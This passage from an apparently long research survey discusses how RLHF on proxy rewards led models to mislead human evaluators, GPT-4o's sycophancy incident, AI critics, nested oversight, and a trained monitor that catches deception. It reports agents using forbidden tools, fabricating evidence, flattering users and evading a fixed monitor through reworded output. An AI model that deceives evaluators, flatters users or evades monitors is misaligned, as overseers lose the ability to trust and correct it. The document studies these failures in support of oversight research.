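| Task and proxy reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | False positive rate, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
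| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the language model was trained with the task-specific reward model, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

These figures also indicate which kind of error grew. The error rate is the share of outputs wrongly approved plus the share wrongly rejected, while the approval rate minus the correctness rate is the first share minus the second. This difference is the earlier equation for J_obs − J applied to yes-or-no judgements.

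If correctness did not change, wrongly approved programs rose by about 14 percentage points and wrongly rejected ones hardly rose. With the general reward model, wrongly approved answers rose by about 8 points and wrongly rejected ones fell by 1. With the task-specific model, wrongly approved answers rose by about 11 points and wrongly rejected ones by about 5. Approval and overestimation both increased in each setting, so the trained model meets the definition of deceptive inflation relative to the starting model.

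Wen and colleagues checked several other explanations. The result was not due to a few gullible evaluators, because error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming. Evaluators did not make less effort either. Those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

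The researchers also trained models with actual correctness as the reward, and had people judge the results on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose. Approval and false positives rose much less than under the proxy rewards, and approval sometimes fell. This suggests that the misleading behavior came from the proxy rewards and not from reinforcement learning itself.

The evaluators' written comments help explain what changed. Both the starting model and the trained one made up evidence in the reading task, but the starting model's evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and it sometimes defended one answer and then switched to the other. The trained model argued consistently for its choice and gave more plausible quotations and statistics.

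In programming, the trained model's wrong programs used fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators relied on running tests instead of reading the code. In one example, a wrong program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of them, but its errors were easier to catch because its structure was clear.

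Wen and colleagues had people judge each model only before and after RLHF, so the results don't show whether the effect grew steadily with training or appeared only after the proxy reward had risen far enough.

### Limited time and missing information

The evaluators in the reading task had all the information they needed to find the right answer, but they had only three minutes to read a 5,000-token passage, which takes roughly 15 minutes at an ordinary pace. The programmers could see the code and run it on any input, but they had to think of an input that would make it fail. People with enough time and skill could have judged both tasks correctly, and untimed readers had established the correct answers for the reading task.

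The theorem of Lang and colleagues does not directly cover this situation. Their evaluator sees a fixed set of observations that depends only on what happened, and errs because those observations fit several possibilities. One could stretch their framework by counting only the sentences an evaluator read, or the tests they ran, as observations, but the evaluator chooses what to read, and the model's argument can influence that choice. For example, a confident quotation may lead a reader to check the quoted sentence and skip the one that contradicts it.

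The equation linking errors to J_obs − J still holds, so the practical difference is the remedy. The readers would have done better with more time and the programmers with more skill, but the people watching the robot hand needed a different view.

Wen and colleagues did not vary the evaluators' time or skill, so the experiment does not separate the effects of the two. They name the lack of evaluators with different abilities as a limitation. The time limit probably mattered, because readers used their full three minutes and programmers used more than nine of their ten.

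### The story that the reward model never saw

Wen and colleagues presented their training as a standard RLHF pipeline. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, based on a review of the code and a partial rerun of the experiments. They had planned to build on the work, but became suspicious when their trained models answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered "B" 88.5% of the time.

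In the code, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The code also cut the policy's input to 482 tokens, about a tenth of an average passage. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the cut passages with the full ones, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the cut versions did not contain enough information to determine the answer.

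A policy that correctly answered the 12% of questions that were answerable and guessed on the rest would be right about 56% of the time, unless the wording of the questions or answers provided clues. The starting policy was already right about 52% of the time, so it had much more to gain from being persuasive than from being accurate.

Using the general reward model, Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which the proxy reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, which required switching to Llama 3.1, a newer model that accepts longer inputs. They also had the model reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the proxy reward also rose.

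A further run kept the new model and prompts but again gave the policy shortened passages and the reward model no passage. Accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the proxy reward rose. Restoring the passages therefore explains the large gain in accuracy, but the decline must have disappeared because of the newer model, the changed prompts or both. The researchers did not test the two changes separately.

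According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers regard the flawed reward model as part of the design, because people with limited time cannot check long passages either. This is a reasonable way to study flawed supervision, but the original paper did not mention that the reward model lacked the passage, and a developer who noticed the omission would normally correct it. Because of the omission, the reading experiment involved two different failures. The reward model lacked the passage, while the human evaluators had it but lacked the time to check it. The policy trained against this reward model also misled the evaluators.

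The critique weakens the programming result less. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that were harder to read. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that experiment with longer limits. They also did not repeat the reading experiment with the task-specific reward model, although they expect it to have the same problem.

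They also did not repeat the human study. They argue that a policy probably has to exploit the reward model before it can learn to exploit people, so their rerun counts against the original conclusion. But a model that is right 72% of the time could still give more convincing wrong answers than it did before training, and the rerun cannot settle this without people to judge those answers.

The finding that people approved more wrong outputs from the trained models therefore still holds for two small models trained on flawed rewards. The evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect is much weaker than it first appeared, and Chandna and colleagues think the reported effects are probably inflated. Fluri also co-wrote a broader critique, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*. It argues that many studies of deception and sycophancy lead researchers to overinterpret what models do,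 partly because concepts are ambiguous and too few experiments isolate a cause. In the reading task, the missing passages and the choice of model affected the result as much as the RLHF method did.

### User approval as a training signal

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products whose developers trained on feedback from their own users. They consider user feedback importantly different from feedback from paid annotators. OpenAI's update of GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, is an example of the problems user feedback can cause.

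OpenAI finished rolling out the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check." It adds that user feedback can sometimes favor more agreeable answers.

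A small change in the weights given to reward signals can reverse which behavior training rewards. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the primary signal but 2 points higher on user feedback. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it scores 0.2 points higher, and training pushes the model toward flattery. These numbers are illustrative because OpenAI did not publish its weights.

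The proxy in this case was the weighted combination of signals. The true goal was answers that served users well, for which OpenAI had no single measure. Its pre-launch tests missed the problem. They included no test for sycophancy, and the other automated evaluations generally looked good.

OpenAI also tried the model on a small number of users, using measures such as thumbs ratings, preferences between two answers, and usage patterns. These users seemed to like it, but the trial relied partly on the same kind of feedback used in training, so it was likely to share the same bias. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

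User approval had played some part in training before this update. OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company uses thumbs ratings when shaping its models' behavior, and blames the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer account describes the ratings as an additional reward signal introduced by the update. Both descriptions can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way, but neither account makes this clear.

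The evidence about the cause is also limited. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part." It did not publish a comparison between training with and without the thumbs signal, or measurements of sycophancy at different points in training, so it is unclear how much the signal contributed or whether the effect would have grown with more training. The incident does show that a model can pass a test of user approval and still be worse for users.

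The users could see the whole answer, unlike in the CUDA example, where command-line errors were hidden. But people who rate advice right after getting it can't yet know how it will turn out. That is missing information in the sense of the theorem, because the relevant part of the trajectory has not happened yet. Some users may also enjoy agreement, even when they would judge it differently later. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which could help with both problems if users eventually learn whether the advice was good.

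### Later evidence on ratings and preferences

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern when comparing a model before and after RLHF. After training, more than 80% of the model's answers received the highest rating for user satisfaction, which the paper gives as a 48% increase. In a set of marketplace scenarios, the model also used more misleading language, in the form of empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). On a set of political questions, weasel words rose by around 9.8%, empty rhetoric by 6.1%, and the other two by just over 4% each.

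The proxy was the satisfaction rating, and the frequency of misleading language served as the measure of honesty. The results support the view that approval and honesty can move in opposite directions, but they measure what the model wrote, not what readers came to believe. They also compare only two points in training, as Wen and colleagues did.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) found that human annotators and AI judges failed to notice when their stated preferences were swapped for ones they had not expressed, an effect known as choice blindness. The test did not involve a policy trained to win approval, so it does not measure a training effect. But it casts doubt on the assumption that a comparison records a stable preference. Wu also found that standard checks on reward models cannot identify the resulting errors, which is a problem because developers often rely on these checks to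 decide whether their labels are good enough.

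## Whether AI assistance restores accurate evaluation

Some of the misled evaluators had too little time or skill to check the work, and others could not see the part that mattered. Recursive reward modeling gives both groups an AI assistant that reads more than they can, checks details and reports what it finds. The assistant only helps if its reports are accurate, and developers train it with reward modeling, the method they are trying to repair.

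### The induction step

The induction that Leike and colleagues hoped for starts from agent 1, whose work the evaluator can judge alone. The step to agent k assumes that agent k − 1 reports accurately on agent k's work. It then requires three things:

1. With these reports, the evaluator judges agent k's work accurately.
2. The reward model learns those judgements and stays accurate on the new behavior that training produces.
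3. Training against the reward model produces an agent k that does its job well.

If all three hold and agent k's job is to help judge agent k + 1, its reports are accurate and the argument repeats.

Each assistant trains against a reward model, which it can overoptimize. A critic trained past the point where its critiques are best would earn more and more proxy reward as its critiques got worse.

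Partial observability affects the evaluator's judgement in two places. The evaluator judges agent k partly by reading agent k − 1's report, so they cannot see what the report leaves out. They also had to judge such reports while training agent k − 1. If they could not check those reports against the facts, they rewarded reports that looked thorough, and Lang and colleagues' theorem applies to agent k − 1 as it does to any other agent.

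Leike and colleagues left open whether errors accumulate, but suggested that developers might be able to make the process self-correcting, for example with ensembles of agents or with agents trained to look for mistakes. A simple model shows what is at stake. Let e_k be the share of agent k's work that contains an error nobody catches. Suppose each step passes on a multiple a of the previous agent's errors and adds new errors b:

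e_k = a · e_(k−1) + b

If a is less than 1, the error rate never exceeds b/(1 − a). With b = 2% and a = 0.5, it stays below 4% however long the chain is. With the same b and a = 1, it reaches 20% after ten steps. With a = 1.5, it reaches 26% after five steps and 99% after eight. The induction works only if a is below 1, and a low error rate in the first agent does not show that a is below 1.

### Experiments with AI critiques

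Most experiments on assisted evaluation cover a single step. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let people consult an unreliable chat assistant while working on difficult tasks. Participants did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than they did without it.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model on human examples to summarize one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting, and to write critiques pointing out flaws in such summaries. Labelers then searched summaries for flaws, either alone or with eight of the model's critiques. With the critiques, they found about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. They criticized 78% of the model's own summaries with help and 54% without it, and their average rating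 was 4.9 out of 7 with help, compared with 5.6 without it.

A labeler who is shown many critiques might accept bad ones, so the researchers also had people write summaries that each deliberately hid a flaw. Labelers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with assistance. The people who wrote these summaries considered 73% of the unassisted critiques valid and 71% of the assisted ones, so the extra critiques were about as good as the others. Assisted labelers still missed more than half of the hidden flaws, even though an ordinary reader can understand the texts.

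The model in this experiment learned by imitating people, so there was no reward model to overoptimize. Larger models were better at criticizing their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticize. Saunders and colleagues did not know whether this trend would hold if models learned to write both the answers and the critiques through reinforcement learning.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write critiques of computer code. They trained a reward model on contractors' ratings of critiques, then trained CriticGPT against it. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human contractors 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors and more than 80% of the time on code with deliberately inserted bugs. The contractors had a median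 of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. The CriticGPT models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training examples that raters had marked as flawless.

The critics sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, which could lead an evaluator to reject good code. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also reported more false ones. To control this trade-off, the researchers selected from 28 candidate critiques the one with the highest total of its reward-model score and a bonus for each passage it commented on. Contractors who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

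How the researchers got accurate ratings matters for the induction. They expected contractors to have trouble verifying obscure claims in a critique or noticing problems it missed, so they had contractors insert bugs into the code and describe each one before rating critiques. Raters then knew at least one problem that a good critique should catch. Raters agreed with each other less often on unmodified code, and critics trained on those ratings performed worse.

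Inserting bugs therefore restores the evaluator's view by supplying part of the answer in advance. The technique works only if people can create the kind of flaw they want the critic to find. They can do this for ordinary Python programs, but it is much less clear that they could plant realistic flaws in work they do not understand. The experiments evaluated critiques but did not train a further agent on the improved judgements, so they did not test the rest of the induction step.

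### Chains of overseers

Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model oversight as a contest between an overseer and a stronger system. Each side has an Elo rating for the oversight task, and a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A side's rating rises linearly with its general ability, but is flat at the bottom, where it cannot do the task, and at the top, where further ability makes no difference. The researchers checked the model on a version of Nim, then fitted it to four oversight games: Mafia, debate, finding backdoors in code, and a wargame.

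They also studied nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. This closely resembles the recursion in reward modeling. They identified conditions under which nested oversight succeeds and calculated the number of levels that maximizes its chance of success.

A simplified version shows why the best number of levels can be small. Suppose the final system is 400 points stronger than the first overseer, the levels are evenly spaced, and oversight must succeed independently at every level. Suppose also that ratings rise one for one with ability, and that an overseer has a fixed advantage over an opponent of equal ability.

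| Overseer's advantage at equal ability | 1 level | 2 levels | 3 levels | 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 9% | 6% | 3% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 56% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 94% | 93% |

Each added level of recursion lowers the chance of success unless the evaluator has an advantage. With an advantage, adding levels helps at first because it shrinks the gaps between neighboring levels, but each level is also another chance to fail. The advantage is a numerical form of Assumption 2, that evaluating is easier than producing, and recursion can use it but cannot create it.

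### A trained monitor and a fixed verifier

Li and colleagues train an assistant to expose deception by the agent it watches. Their method is a game with two players and a referee. The agent does a task and earns the observed reward. A monitor reads the full record of what the agent did and either describes a deception or reports that there is none. A verifier, which is a fixed language model, scores the monitor's statement. A perfect verifier gives c points for exposing a deception that the record proves, 0 for correctly reporting none, and −c for anything else, such as an invented accusation or a missed deception. The monitor's payoff is this score, and the agent's payoff is

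observed reward − λ · score

The researchers study equilibria in which the monitor makes the highest-scoring statement about every possible record and the agent chooses its best policy given that monitor. They prove that at least one exists in every finite version of the game. In every such equilibrium, the monitor is accurate and the agent does not deceive, provided that:

- at least one policy with the highest true return involves no deception;
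- the verifier's average score for any record and statement differs from the perfect score by less than c/2;
- the penalty outweighs the extra credit that deception earns from the evaluator.

The c/2 limit on the verifier's error follows from the scoring rule. Under perfect scoring, a correct statement beats an incorrect one by at least c. A verifier that can be wrong by up to ε may score the correct statement ε too low and the incorrect one ε too high, which reduces the guaranteed lead to c − 2ε. This is positive when ε is less than c/2, so the monitor still scores highest by telling the truth.

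In the earlier CUDA example, hiding errors had an observed return of 4.5 and showing them 3.5. Suppose only hidden failures count as deception. They occur in half of the runs, so the penalty from a perfect verifier lowers the hiding agent's return by λc/2 on average, and showing errors becomes the better choice once λc is more than 2.

Verifier error makes deterrence harder. In the worst case, the verifier scores the hiding agent's records ε too low and the honest agent's records ε too high, which shrinks the difference in penalty from λc/2 to λ(c/2 − 2ε). With ε = 0.2c, λc has to exceed 10. With ε = 0.25c, the difference is zero, so no λ is large enough. That error is well within the c/2 limit that ensures an accurate monitor, so deterring an agent that deceives only some of the time can require a more accurate verifier than monitoring does.

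The researchers tested the method on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In a search task, the agent had access to a lookup tool that returned the right answer, but its instructions did not authorize it to use the tool. A shopping task included two such tools. In a role-playing task, the agent had a private log of its own past misconduct, and a user asked about the consequences. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter agent.

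| Method | Role-play deception rate | Search: correct without the forbidden tool | Search: used the forbidden tool | Shopping: success without forbidden tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 69% | 33% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Task reward only | 31% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Fixed monitor | 97% | 38% | 25% | 81% |
| Trained monitor | 7% | 47% | 0% | 86% |
| Trained 3B monitor | 6% | 48% | 0% | 85% |

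Training on the task reward alone taught the agent to use the forbidden search tool every time, but deception in role-play fell from 69% to 31%. Training the monitor made a large difference in role-play and search and a small one in shopping. Under another kind of fixed monitor, deception fell early in training and then rose sharply, because the agent found wording that got past the monitor and training reinforced that wording. A monitor that keeps training can learn to catch the new wording. This is the same kind of online feedback that prevented persistent reward hacking in Atari, except that the labels come from the verifier.

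Li and colleagues built the verifier from three parts. A program first checks that the monitor's quotations appear in the record. The language model then judges whether the quoted evidence supports the accusation, reasoning step by step before giving a score. The researchers removed one part at a time and measured the results in a search task.

| Verifier | Valid accusations rejected | Invalid accusations approved | Measured error, as a share of c | Agent used the forbidden tool |
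|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, 8B model | 9% | 2% | 0.18 | 0% |
| Complete, Gemma 4B model | 24% | 7% | 0.49 | 0.5% |
| No quotation check | 2% | 51% | 1.01 | 99.9% |
| No step-by-step reasoning | 87% | 0% | 1.74 | 100% |

With a poor verifier, the agent cheated nearly every time, even though the monitor was still training. The verifier must therefore be accurate, as the evaluator must be in ordinary reward modeling. This is progress, because checking an accusation is easier than judging a whole piece of work, but the guarantee still depends on a fixed judge.

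The measured errors also do not establish that the theorem's condition holds, because they are averages over cases and the condition limits the worst-case error. Each value in the table is twice the larger of the two error rates, since mistaking a valid accusation for an invalid one moves the score by 2c. A verifier that always rejects one particular valid accusation has an error of 2c in that case, however accurate it is elsewhere, and training would reward an agent for finding that case. The agents in these experiments did not find enough such cases to bring the forbidden tool back.

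The accusations in the search and shopping tasks were also easy to check. The verifier compared a quotation showing that the agent used a tool with another showing that the tool was off limits. It was instructed to give no credit for accusations that an answer was merely wrong or badly reasoned, so detecting honest mistakes and poor work still depends on the same evaluator as before. In the main experiments, the verifier was at least as large as the agent, including in the run with the smaller monitor.

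### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or getting an AI system to tell people what it knows when they know too little to check its answers. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) summarizes one of their scenarios. An AI system predicts biological processes in great detail but cannot explain them to people. It designs a drug, and human trials show no problem because the side effects take many years to appear. An equally capable assistant might predict the side effects too, but it could not give the evaluator a reason they could verify.

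Ordinary training does not solve the problem. Suppose developers reward an assistant whenever the evaluator judges its answer to be correct. The assistant could report what it predicts, or it could report what the evaluator would conclude from the available evidence. Both strategies give the same answers when the evaluator's conclusions are right, but when the evaluator is wrong, the second scores higher because it agrees with the evaluator.

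Saunders and colleagues compared how well a model could tell that a summary was flawed with how well it could write a critique pointing out the flaw. They found no clear sign that the gap between these abilities narrowed as models grew, and concluded that larger models may still have relevant knowledge they do not put into words. Leike, who worked on the study, called the gap surprisingly small and said that later attempts to find a clear example of such a gap in toy tasks and in code had failed, though it worried him that the gap did not shrink with model size. For summaries, people decided which ones were flawed, so the measurement could not detect knowledge of flaws that people would not recognize.

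His proposed response is to reject work without evidence. If an agent writes code that depends on a number being prime but cannot show that it is, the assistant can point out the missing evidence and the evaluator can reject the code. This protects against a deceptive agent but also discards correct work, so people may have to use slower methods or do the task themselves. Li and colleagues' verifier applies a similar rule to accusations. A monitor that correctly flags deception but cannot quote evidence for it gains no reward for doing so.

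### Whether evaluation is easier than generation

Leike argues that evaluation is easier than generation in many fields, which gives people with AI assistance an advantage over AI systems of similar ability. His examples include problems in NP; sports, where spectators can see who is winning without being able to play well; consumer products, where buyers can compare phones they could not build; and jobs, where employers judge their staff with far less effort than the work takes.

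His most detailed example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet in an experiment, separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show accuracy, because two committees can share a mistaken idea of what makes a good paper.

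Leike himself names exceptions. Writing a signature is easier than telling whether one is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether an encrypted file contains one. He also warns that inputs designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. An AI system could plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who did not know this was possible would miss it.

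Critics can turn that concession into a general objection. Leike's examples mostly show that evaluation is easier for ordinary work, but training favors answers that the evaluator overrates. This happened in the 2022 experiment even with small models that had no aim to mislead anyone. Evaluation might be easier for nearly every answer and still fail on the answers that heavy optimization produces.

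Another objection comes from obfuscated arguments, which are wrong arguments whose flaw even a capable and honest assistant cannot point to. Leike discusses an example with prime numbers. Every prime N except 2 divides 2^(N−1) − 1. Dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves a remainder of 64, so 91 is not prime, but this test does not reveal its factors, 7 and 13. If N has hundreds of digits, an assistant may know that it is not prime but be unable to name a factor, and some debate rules would accept only a factor as a refutation.

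Leike replies that an assistant could explain the test, which is good evidence in itself. The objection then applies only to knowledge that no explainable test supports, as in the drug scenario. *Calibrating Conservatism* cites later theoretical work by Brown-Cohen and colleagues on when recursive debate remains sound despite obfuscated arguments.

He is most doubtful about work that nobody can safely try out. He leaves open whether code is easier to evaluate than to write when the evaluator can't run it. If the code might contain a hidden attack, people have to review it before running it, and rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw. He also expects recursive reward modeling to stop working at some point, but claims it only has to work long enough to supervise AI systems that do alignment research. He says his examples suggest, but don't prove, that such research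 is easier to evaluate than to produce.

Leike also co-wrote the 2024 paper on code critics, which restates both parts of his view. It says that evaluating an answer is typically faster and easier than writing an ideal one, but predicts that models will soon produce work that "even seasoned experts are unable to reliably assess." The contractors in that study already caught fewer inserted bugs than the critics did.
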